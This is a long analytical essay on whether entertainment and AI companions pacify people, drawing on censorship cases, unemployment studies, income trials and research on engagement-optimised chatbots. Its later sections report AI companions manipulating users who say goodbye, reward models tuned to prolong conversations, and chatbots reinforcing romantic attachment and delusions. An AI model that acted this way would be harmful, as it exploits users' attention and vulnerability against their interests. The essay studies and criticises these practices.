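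When China blocked Instagram, about 53 per cent of its users there kept using it through a VPN. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. VPNs also gave users access to other blocked sites, and the number of new Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600 per cent that day. Most of the newcomers were not looking for politics. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But by their second day on Twitter, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, though Hobbs and Roberts could not tell which of these readers were in mainland China.

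Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People got around the censorship to keep up a habit, whether or not the ban angered them, and the tool they used also gave them access to political content.

This is good evidence that a ban on entertainment can politicise people, but the mechanism is different from the one that would support the pacification claim. The people Hobbs and Roberts saw becoming more political had kept their entertainment and also gained access to news. The 47 per cent who gave up Instagram would be a better test, but the data do not show whether they became more political, moved to a Chinese photo app or took up something else.

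Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect mainly when a government acts suddenly and people have no good substitute. China had spent years building domestic alternatives to most foreign platforms, and the Beijing students who ignored foreign news could already watch as much Chinese video as they liked.

### Egypt goes offline

In the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protest against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government shut down the internet and mobile phone networks across the country. Protests then spread through Cairo and other cities. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues in his book chapter *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (2017) that the shutdown helped them spread.

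Hassanpour's explanation is that the shutdown affected people who had paid no attention to politics, forced people to talk face to face, and broke one large protest into many local ones. As CBS News summarised it, people had to leave home to check on their families and find out what was happening, and some then met a protest on the way. Benton's *In Unsettled Times, Media Can Be a Call to Action* describes the broader and more provocative thesis that media can leave people content to watch events from the couch even during a revolution.

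A model of protest explains why less communication might produce more action. Each person joins once a large enough share of the people they can observe has joined, and a few start on their own. Someone who joins when a third of their contacts do would stay at home if they followed 30 people online and three were protesting. If the network went down and they could see only six neighbours, two of whom were protesting, they would join. But someone with six neighbours who were not protesting would become less likely to join, so the effect of a shutdown depends on where the first protesters live.

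The timing makes Egypt a poor test of this model. The shutdown fell on a Friday, when activists had already called for mass protests after midday prayers. The Muslim Brotherhood, the country's largest opposition group, also put its organisation behind the protests that day, so crowds would probably have grown even with the internet on. After access returned on 2 February, huge crowds kept gathering until Mubarak resigned nine days later, so getting the internet back did not keep people at home.

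Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, also finds that the blackout helped to mobilise people, but treats social media and face-to-face contact as complementary. In his account, the internet helped to bring the first protesters together, and people relied on street-level communication once it was cut off. This account fits the events better than the idea that Facebook had been keeping Egyptians at home.

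### Nepal bans 26 platforms

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms that had not registered with the authorities, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and WhatsApp. Many families relied on these services to talk to relatives working abroad. On 8 September young people marched against corruption and the ban, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

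Nepal's leaders lost power within a week of banning social media, but the anger against them was older than the ban, so the loss of a distraction does not by itself explain their fall. For weeks, users had been sharing videos that contrasted the luxury holidays and designer clothes of politicians' children with the lives of ordinary Nepalis. About a fifth of young people in the labour force had no job, and many others had gone abroad to find one. According to the pacification claim, social media should have kept these young people quiet, but they had found a grievance there and a shared language for it.

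TikTok had registered in time and stayed online, so young Nepalis still had a highly absorbing entertainment app. They used it to spread the videos and the calls to march. Restoring the other platforms did not calm the protesters, who by then were also angry about the killings.

Afterwards, many of them met on Discord, a chat service that became popular among video game players. More than 100,000 people joined one group to discuss who should lead the country, and its members favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, in a poll. She became interim prime minister on 12 September, after talks that also involved the president and the army. The protesters had used a service associated with games to organise politically, much as the crowd in Constantinople had used the Hippodrome.

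### What a ban can and cannot reveal

A ban can make people more political for reasons unrelated to lost entertainment. It angers them, cuts them off from their families, draws attention to what the government wants to hide and sends some of them to tools that open other blocked sites. If the pacification claim is right, people who lose their entertainment and find no replacement should start to demand more on other matters, such as jobs or benefits, even if they do not blame the government for the loss. The cases of Egypt and Nepal do not test this prediction, and the Instagram study lacks data on people who lost access and found no replacement.

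The shutdowns in Egypt and Nepal do not refute the claim that digital entertainment pacifies populations, because they lasted less than a week and happened during or just before political crises. A technical fault that cut off games and video for several months, but left news and messaging working, would be a much better test. Randomised trials in which volunteers switch off their social media feeds at least avoid provoking anger at a censor.

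The cases are better evidence of what a government would risk by withdrawing a product that people depend on. Instagram's most active users, who received the most likes and comments, were the most likely to find a way round the block. An AI companion would be harder to replace than a photo app, so its users might fight hard to keep it. Their demand would be political, like the protest in Marienberg over the satellite dish, but a government could satisfy it by restoring access to the companion.

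## What people do without work: time diaries and income trials

If absorbing entertainment is what keeps idle people quiet, idle people without it should press their demands harder. Conditions in an Austrian village in the early 1930s, long before television, came close to a test of this.

### Marienthal

Marienthal, south-east of Vienna, had about 1,500 inhabitants and one large employer, a textile factory that closed in stages between 1929 and early 1930. About three quarters of the village's 478 families then depended on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32 and published the results as *Marienthal* (1933). They had planned to study workers' leisure until Otto Bauer, a leader of the Social Democrats, told them that unemployment was more urgent. They asked, among other things, whether unemployment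 made people revolutionary or apathetic.

They found mostly apathy. The village library stopped charging for loans, yet loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931. The Social Democratic party lost about a third of its local members, and most clubs shrank, except for a few that offered financial benefits, such as a cremation society. Between 1927 and 1930, subscriptions to the party's serious daily newspaper fell by about 60 per cent, although the unemployed could get it at a reduced price. Subscriptions to a lighter party paper with more entertainment fell by only 27 per cent.

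People also lost their sense of time. The researchers secretly watched villagers walking along the main street and found that nearly two thirds of the men stopped at least twice. Women, who still had households to run, stopped much less often. When the team asked men to write down what they did each hour, the men struggled to fill the page. One described part of his morning as "in the meantime, midday comes around".

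So people can withdraw from public life even when they have no mass entertainment. If a town loses its jobs to AI, and its people play games all day and stop going to meetings, the games may have had little to do with the drop in attendance. Marienthal doesn't rule out an effect from entertainment, though, since games might have made the villagers withdraw even further.

Idleness is also hard to separate from poverty there. Relief was low and ran out after some months, and officials could cut off anyone they caught earning a little on the side. The families the researchers called unbroken averaged 34 schillings a month per adult, counting children as fractions of an adult, while those they called apathetic averaged 19. A basic income that covered rent and food would at least remove the poverty. Unemployment also didn't make people apathetic everywhere. Gary King and others showed in *Ordinary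 Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008) that jobless workers in Germany turned disproportionately to the Communists in the same years.

### Better games and shorter working hours

A more recent case is that of young American men, who had plenty of entertainment. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues asked in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021) whether better video games had led men aged 21 to 30 to work less. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which each respondent describes the previous day in a 24-hour diary, and excluded full-time students under 25.

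| Hours per week, men aged 21 to 30 | 2004–07 | 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| All leisure, including some sleep and meals | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| Computer use for leisure, including games | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Games alone | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Television and films | 17.4 | 15.8 |
| Socialising | 7.8 | 7.6 |

Men aged 31 to 55 cut their working time by only half an hour and did not increase their leisure computing at all.

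These averages could mean that games improved and men worked less in order to play, or that employers needed fewer young men, who then filled their free hours with games. To distinguish between these explanations, Aguiar and colleagues used the idea of a leisure luxury, an activity that takes a more than proportional share of any extra free time. They sorted young men into groups by education, region and industry, because the recession of 2007–09 reduced work far more in some of these groups than in others. They then looked at how the groups with more free time had spent it. For each 1 per cent of additional leisure, young men spent about 2.5 per cent more time on leisure computing, 1.2 per cent more on television, 0.8 per cent more on sleep, meals and personal care, and 0.5 per cent more on socialising. For older men and for women, computing was only a mild luxury.

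Aguiar and colleagues then estimated how much young men's computing time would have grown if games had stayed the same. They assumed that sleeping, eating and washing had become neither more nor less enjoyable since 2004. Young men's time on these activities had risen by 6.7 per cent. Computing time responds about 3.3 times as strongly to extra leisure, so it should have risen by about 22 per cent. It actually rose by 60 per cent, and they attributed the remaining 38 percentage points to better technology. Online play, new consoles and social media all arrived or spread in the mid-2000s.

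Better games make an hour of free time worth more, so it takes a higher wage to get someone to give it up. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that this wage rose by 2.5 per cent. A man who would once have taken a job at 18 dollars an hour would now want about 45 cents more. They combine this figure with other economists' estimates of how strongly people's hours respond to pay, and conclude that better leisure technology reduced young men's working time by 2.2 per cent, or some 50 minutes a week. That is nearly half of the fall in young men's hours, and almost three quarters of the amount by which their hours fell more than older men's.

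The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.9 points implies a likely range from about 0.4 to 4 per cent, and other plausible assumptions in the paper give central figures between 1.5 and 5.2 per cent. The method also counts any general change in taste as an improvement in technology, even if, for example, young men came to enjoy gaming more because their friends had taken it up.

Earlier versions of the study are still widely quoted, with different numbers. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) put the fall in hours at 1.5 to 3.0 per cent, and Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2018) revised this to 1.5 to 3.1 per cent. The low figure is based on the assumption that men live on their own wages, so they have to spend less when they work less. The high figure is based on the assumption that a dollar stays worth the same to them, for example because their parents make up the lost income. The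 published paper uses only the second assumption, so its 2.2 per cent should be compared with the earlier 3.1. It is lower mainly because the final version assumes that working hours respond less strongly when free time becomes more valuable.

Parents did often make up the loss. In the 2018 version, Aguiar and colleagues report that 67 per cent of young men without jobs lived with a parent or other close relative in 2012–15, up from 46 per cent in 2000–03. These households resemble Miessler's proposal on a small scale, with parents in place of the state. The share of all men in their twenties who called themselves very or pretty happy rose from 84 per cent in 2001–05 to 89 per cent in 2011–15, while among older men it fell from 89 to 85 per cent. But only a few hundred young men answered in each period, so the rise could be due to chance. The happiness figures, which the published paper leaves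 out, also combine men with and without jobs, so they cannot show whether the jobless gamers were happy.

### Did men leave work to play?

*Xboxes and Ex-workers?* (Kimbrough, 2019) used the same diaries to study men who had recently left work. All the diary respondents had answered an employment survey two to five months earlier, so the paper could identify men who had lost or given up a job in between. If they had left work to play games, they should have been playing a lot. In 2010–17, employed men in their twenties averaged 3.0 hours of gaming a week, and those who had recently left work averaged between 4.1 and 5.5 hours, depending on what they did next. The difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Men who had been out of the labour force for longer averaged 10.4 hours.

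Heavy gaming seems mostly to follow the loss of a job. Kimbrough thinks that weaker demand from employers explains the fall in young men's work better than gaming does, and that gaming rose because it became more acceptable for jobless men in their early twenties. The increase was mostly among men living with their parents, and gaming largely replaced television, so total screen time hardly changed.

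The average in his test could easily hide a few men who left work in order to play. Few men in the survey had just left a job, and the effect that Aguiar and colleagues estimate is so small that most of those leaving work would have done so for other reasons anyway. The two accounts also overlap, since Aguiar and colleagues attribute only about a tenth of the sharp fall in young men's hours during the recession to better technology. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, reviewed many possible causes of the decline between 1999 and 2018. Of those they could quantify, competition from Chinese imports and the spread of robots reduced employment within age groups the most. They list better leisure technology among the causes on which the evidence is unclear.

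What happens after people lose their jobs may matter more to the pacification claim than why they lose them. The gap between 4 or 5 hours of gaming just after leaving work and 10 hours later on could mean that the habit grows with time. It could equally mean that keen gamers are slower to find new jobs, because the survey does not track the same men from year to year. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that people who lose work in a downturn may develop a taste or skill for gaming that keeps them from returning, but they could not test this with their data. China's government has limited how long minors may play on the assumption that games form such habits.

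None of these studies included a question about what the men wanted from the government. A man who holds out for slightly higher pay may push less for a job programme or more for better wages.

### How people outside work spend their days now

*How NEETs spend their time* (O'Rourke, 2026) uses time diaries from 2021 to 2024 to study Americans aged 16 to 24 who were not in education, employment or training, a group that includes about 12 per cent of young men and 13 per cent of young women. The men spent 7.8 hours a day on leisure and the women 5.5. The men spent about two hours more on gaming, which accounts for almost all of the difference. The women spent 3.5 hours a day on housework and caring for others and the men 1.9, or 5.7 and 2.6 including time spent minding a child while doing something else. American men aged 15 and over who had any leisure on a given day averaged 5.8 hours of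 it in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026).

The men outside work and education also spent 7.8 hours a day alone, compared with 5.6 for other young men. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because O'Rourke doesn't count any time at work, which leaves people without jobs more hours that could count as time alone. Young women outside work and education are a fairer comparison. They spent only 4.6 hours alone, and many of them have small children. Losing a job therefore seems to lead to a life of solitary gaming mainly for people nobody depends on during the day.

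The young men may be less isolated than they look. Respondents report who was with them, so someone who plays online with five friends all evening probably counts as alone, and so, presumably, does someone who talks to an AI companion. The diaries cannot show whether AI companions are already taking over some of these hours.

*Social Contacts, Unemployment, and Experienced Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2022) used British diaries from 2014–15 in which people rated their enjoyment of each activity from 1 to 7. The sample included almost 3,400 people with jobs but only 124 unemployed people, so small differences between the two groups are unreliable.

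| | Employed, with partner | Unemployed, with partner | Employed, single | Unemployed, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking minutes alone per day | 311 | 432 | 452 | 575 |
| Average enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.27 | 5.31 | 5.34 | 5.60 |
| Life satisfaction | 7.81 | 6.56 | 7.18 | 5.94 |

Unemployed people spent about two hours more alone each day than people with jobs, because they lost the company of colleagues and replaced only part of it. Yet they enjoyed their days at least as much as employed people, who rated work lowest of any activity, at about 4.7. Unemployed people with partners got less pleasure than employed people from the same activities, such as housework, and this roughly cancelled out the gain from not working. Unemployed single people enjoyed their days significantly more than single people with jobs.

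However, the unemployed were about a sixth less satisfied with their lives as a whole than the employed. Lower income and poorer health could explain some of that. Decades after the Marienthal study, Jahoda argued that, besides an income, a job gives people a daily structure, regular activity, social contacts, shared purposes and status. People can spend an enjoyable afternoon in company or keeping active and still lack status or purpose.

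A person can have pleasant days and still think that their life is going badly, and that judgement can support a political demand. An AI companion that improved their evenings might therefore make them more content day to day without removing their grievance. But Hoang and Knabe counted people as unemployed only if they had looked for work in the previous four weeks. People who have stopped looking are closer to the pacified bookkeeper, and they may judge their lives differently.

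### A thousand dollars a month

Marienthal's unemployed were poor, and most of the men in the American diaries depended on relatives. Trials of guaranteed income show what people do when they receive regular money without conditions. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to start and fund, ran the most thorough American trial. It randomly assigned 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois to two groups. From late 2020, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

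*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Leisure rose more than any other use of time. Recipients did not move into better jobs, and there was no clear increase in education or training overall, though some younger recipients may have studied more. This is disappointing for those who hope that a basic income alone will turn displaced workers into students. The result is also very different from Marienthal, because most recipients kept working much as before.

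David Broockman and colleagues studied the same people's politics in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024) and found that the cash had little effect on recipients' political views or participation. If cash pacified people, three years of it should have made them at least somewhat less politically active.

In Finland, an unconditional payment seems to have made people more politically active. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month, which they kept if they found work. Salomo Hirvonen, Jerome Schafer and Janne Tukiainen found that the payment raised turnout in the 2017 local elections by about 3 percentage points, with the largest gains among people who seldom voted. The sum was close to the basic unemployment benefit that recipients would otherwise have received. The main difference was that they no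 longer had to report to officials and prove that they were looking for work, so being treated with more trust may have drawn them into politics. A government could therefore make the unemployed more or less politically active by changing the rules attached to their income, without changing the amount.

A much longer-running payment supports the same conclusion. Since the late 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared its casino profits among all its members, whether or not they work. Randall Akee and colleagues found that children from the poorer families were more likely to vote as adults, while their parents' turnout did not change. The payments resemble the income of a rentier state, but the recipients elect the tribe's council, so they have a say over the money.

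The trials are good evidence that modest, regular cash payments do not pacify people by themselves. They provide little evidence about cash combined with AI entertainment, because none of them varied participants' access to games or AI companions. OpenResearch's recipients also knew that the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a strong reason to stay in work.

### When most people have no job

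People without work in today's rich countries are a small and unusual group. They are more likely than others to be ill or to have left school early, both of which also reduce political participation. They live among people who expect adults to have jobs, and many feel ashamed. If AI made most people idle, fewer would blame themselves and more might blame the government or the owners of the machines, so they could be much angrier than the unemployed are now.

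People would also have more company if nearly everyone stopped working. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found in *Time as a Network Good* (2014) that unemployed Americans' mood improves at weekends almost as much as workers' does. Unemployed people get no break from a job on Saturday, so the most likely reason is that their friends and relatives are free. In the British diaries, too, unemployed people were most often alone while others were at work. With nearly everyone free on weekdays, lonely people would have less need of companion chatbots, and organisers would find it easier to get people to meetings.

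Marienthal gives reason to doubt that people who lose their jobs together will stay socially active. About three quarters of its families were out of work and could meet at any hour, and few people there can have blamed themselves for the factory's closure, yet they let their clubs and party branches decline. A decent basic income would prevent a repeat if poverty was the cause, but would help much less if the cause was the loss of structure and purpose. Neither the income trials nor Marienthal can settle which it was, because the trial recipients could still find work and the villagers were poor. No study has yet followed people who had a secure income and no prospect of a job, with or without games.

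## How products are tuned to hold attention: company tests and conversation logs

Games and companions could keep people without work occupied for years only if those people kept coming back. Companies constantly test whether users return, on far more people than any time-diary survey reaches, but they publish few of the results. One exception is Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023 it described in detail how it had tuned a chatbot to keep users talking. The language model it used is long obsolete, but the method does not depend on that model.

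### Chai's system, step by step

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-J, a small open language model, on novels, because training it on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They then added a system for choosing its replies.

1. Chai had 50 million records of conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. Software labelled a reply a success if the user went on to send more messages, and a failure if the user soon stopped. A second kind of label marked a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one. Nobody had to read anything.
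2. A separate, smaller model learned to predict these labels from a reply and the conversation before it. Such a predictor is called a reward model.
3. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies. The reward model scored them, and the app showed the user only the one with the highest score.

Suppose a user writes that they've had a long day and may go to bed early. For each draft reply, the system estimates how likely the user is to continue the conversation and how likely they are to accept the reply without asking for another. The numbers are invented. The last column multiplies the first two, whereas Chai's reward model predicted the combination directly.

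| Draft reply | User continues | User accepts the reply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well, talk soon." | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| "Wait, I have to tell you a secret first." | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| "What made it such a long day?" | 65% | 90% | 59% |
| "Adults need seven to nine hours of sleep." | 30% | 70% | 21% |

A reward model trained only on continuation would pick the draft with the secret, one trained only on acceptance would pick the goodnight, and one trained on both would pick the question about the day. The user would continue 49 per cent of the time if the app picked a draft at random, and 65 per cent of the time if it picked the question about the day. If every turn had the same odds, the average conversation would grow from about 2.0 user messages to 2.9.

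### What Chai's tests found

Chai compared versions of its chatbot on randomly chosen groups of users, with at least 10,000 new users in each group when it measured retention. The paper's summary reports conversations up to 70 per cent longer and retention more than 30 per cent higher. The largest gains in length among the experiments it describes in detail are 51 and 54 per cent. The most informative test ran for thirty days and compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

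| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Users seem to return because they like the replies, so a company that wants to retain them has some reason not to prolong conversations.

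The gains are also relative. If 10 per cent of new users would otherwise still have been chatting on day 30, the best version would have raised that to 13 per cent, and 87 per cent would still have stopped. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) write in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose a large share of their users over time. Chai's experiment is therefore strong evidence that a company can raise use by a third with a cheap filter, but much weaker evidence that it can hold users for years.

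The method favours companies that already have many users. Ten times as much training data raised the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, while a reward model ten times larger raised it by only about 5. Reward models trained on what users did also worked better than those trained on star ratings. The latter lengthened conversations by 10 per cent at most, perhaps because 84 per cent of ratings gave the full four stars.

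### What companion makers do now

The makers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion that began at Microsoft, had the same aim before Chai did. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that they explicitly optimised it for engagement, measured mainly by the number of turns in a conversation, which averaged 23. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts XiaoIce's users at more than 660 million and Character.AI's active users at 28 million.

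Few of these companies now publish what they train their models to do, so most evidence about current practice comes from leaks and visible features. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents about a Meta project to have chatbots write to users first. A chatbot could follow up within 14 days if the user had sent it at least five messages, and the stated purpose was to improve retention. The same month Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an animated companion with an affection score, a feature game designers have used for decades. The score rises as the user talks to her, and higher scores unlock more sexual behaviour.

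These techniques do not always work. In 2024, Meta shut down a set of chatbots based on celebrities less than a year after launching them, even though it could promote them to billions of people.

### How a feed ranks posts

Choosing among four drafts is a small version of what a social media feed does with several hundred posts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a fast, rough step first narrows millions of posts to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how this user would react to each one, mainly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The feed shows the candidates roughly in order of their scores. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls the scoring formula a value model, and on most platforms it is mainly a weighted sum:

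score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In the notes to its published ranking code, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including likes, replies, shares and video views. Blocking an author or reporting a post has a negative weight. X does not give the weights in the notes, though they strongly affect the ranking. Suppose that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A holiday photo that 10 per cent of viewers would like, 1 per cent would reply to and 0.1 per cent would report scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. A provocative opinion that 5 per cent would like, 3 per cent would reply to and 0.1 per cent would report scores 0.05 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.25. The opinion ranks higher although only half as many people would like it.

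X's list also includes dwelling, which means pausing on a post without doing anything else. A 2023 version of the formula apparently left this out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes this as a good choice, because people pause on trashy posts they would never share. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X announced the release of the newer code in January 2026.

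Other platforms optimise for different measures. In 2012 YouTube switched from predicted clicks to predicted watch time, after optimising for clicks had filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. In 2018 Facebook introduced a formula meant to favour posts from friends and family, but content that provoked outrage gained reach instead. Randomised trials have directly measured the political effects of feeds.

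The predictions are also less accurate than many people believe. On most platforms, users engage with less than 1 per cent of the posts the feed recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. People keep scrolling anyway, because skipping a bad post takes only a second.

### Video and games generated for one person

A feed can only select from what people have already made. If software generates each item for one viewer, the same predictions can also guide what it makes. Chai's chatbot already worked this way, since it wrote its four drafts for one user at one moment. A video system could do the same with scenes, for example by bringing back a character whenever the viewer had watched her earlier scenes to the end.

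Such a system would have problems that an ordinary feed does not. A new clip made for one person has no record of how others reacted to it, so the system must predict that person's reaction from the clip's content and the person's history. Generating video is expensive, whereas a stored clip can be shown to a million viewers. A generator that searches for high scores will also find clips that score well only because the prediction is wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a crude precedent in online advertisements that show earwax and toenail fungus. They probably spread because a tiny share of people clicked out of morbid curiosity and the software counted those clicks as success.

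The first AI video feeds, Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025. They mostly showed people clips that other users had generated from written descriptions, and did not generate clips for each viewer. Sora passed a million downloads in less than five days. But the analytics firm Appfigures estimated new downloads fell by 32 per cent in December and by 45 per cent in January, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the app. Press reports linked the decision to the computing power the app used, which OpenAI wanted for other products. Meta kept Vibes and began testing it as a separate app.

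Sora's failure is weak evidence against the prediction that entertainment will become a main business of the large AI companies, since it is only one app. AI video also reaches people through feeds that already have an audience. In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and counted 104 AI-generated clips among the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it.

AI-generated games began with text. AI Dungeon, released in 2019, writes an adventure in response to whatever the player types. Newer systems generate each frame of the picture as the player presses keys. In Oasis, a 2024 imitation of the building game Minecraft, the landscape could change when the player turned round. Google's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, kept a world consistent for a few minutes. When Google opened a version to some paying subscribers in January 2026, it limited each session to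 60 seconds. These newer systems had few goals or rules, so they were closer to demonstrations than to games. They have existed for only about two years, so nobody can know whether they keep people playing for longer.

People stay with established games partly for their friends, progress and skills, none of which requires generated worlds. AI may therefore matter sooner as a source of characters than as a source of worlds. In May 2025 Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to Fortnite, a shooting game with a huge audience, and players could hold spoken conversations with him.

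### Manipulative goodbyes

Unlike users of a feed, users of a companion often say when they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations on three chatbots. On two of the chatbots, they did so in more than half of the longest conversations. The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

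| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Some companions said they would suffer alone, and others described grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

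The audit cannot show that anyone intended this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions to the model or other training. Chai, the company with the best-documented engagement system, had the lowest rate of the five. Some of the companions also play characters from romantic fiction, where people cling to departing lovers.

To test the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. In the most effective reply, the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went. People who received it stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After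 the other four replies, the average stay was 42 to 63 seconds.

All five tactics clearly kept people in the conversation longer, but by at most 82 seconds. A promise of one more thing also almost forces a polite person to ask what it is. Of 250 people who answered a manipulative reply, about 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving. Curiosity and sometimes anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. The study did not follow anyone to the next day, so it cannot show whether such replies bring people back.

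In a further experiment, people read the replies and imagined using the app. Replies about neglect and physical restraint made them much more likely to say that they would quit, but the promise of one more thing did not. A company that tested all five tactics would therefore probably keep this last one, the most effective, because it lengthens use without annoying people. De Freitas adds that a companion that seems upset makes users want to look after it, as well as to be looked after. If so, leaving should become harder as the attachment grows. Nobody has tested this yet, although the one experiment on earlier contact compared 5 minutes of conversation with 15 and found no difference.

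### Logs from users in delusional spirals

The most detailed evidence on long attachments to chatbots comes from people whom the chatbots seem to have harmed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 such people, many of them from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages by category, and its labels matched those of human readers 78 per cent of the time.

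Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at a similar point. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next three messages.

In the logs, romantic talk is correlated with longer conversations, but this doesn't show that the romance keeps people talking. A person who is falling in love with a chatbot will both say so and stay longer. The 19 people came forward because something had gone badly wrong, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such attachments are.

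These users were intensely engaged and used the chatbot for long periods, but many were agitated rather than calm. Some wanted to alert the media, security agencies or scientists to what they believed they had discovered, and one tried to found a church. Another, who had come to believe OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### How common such conversations are

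Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published much better figures on frequency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using AI models to classify them so that no person read them. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. The paper shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*.

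In 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, there was severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about government persecution. In 0.048 per cent there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent that they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

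Even at the same low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates may well be higher on companion apps, since roughly 40 per cent of Claude's conversations concern software. The study counts conversations, not people, so it cannot distinguish a few users who have many such conversations from many users who have one. It records regret only when a user returns to the same conversation to express it.

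Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Even conversations in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief scored above average. A company that trained its models directly on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without measuring time spent. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own preference models, a reward model that learns mainly from people's choices between replies. They had it choose among up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its choices made such answers neither much more nor much less common, so it did not reproduce users' apparent preference for them or correct the problem.

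People can be disempowered in this sense without becoming passive. Some users took Claude's harsh judgements of neighbours or institutions as a reason to act more aggressively against them. A laid-off driver who has a chatbot write every letter to the labour ministry relies on it heavily but is still making demands. None of the company tests or log studies measured whether people vote less, organise less or make fewer demands after months of use. Trials of companion chatbots have at least tracked users' loneliness and dependence over time.

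### Companies' promises about time spent

Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often say they do not optimise for time spent. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it judged ChatGPT by whether people had done what they came for, rather than by time or clicks. It made a similar promise about the Sora feed. Anthropic writes in its published principles for Claude that the model should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

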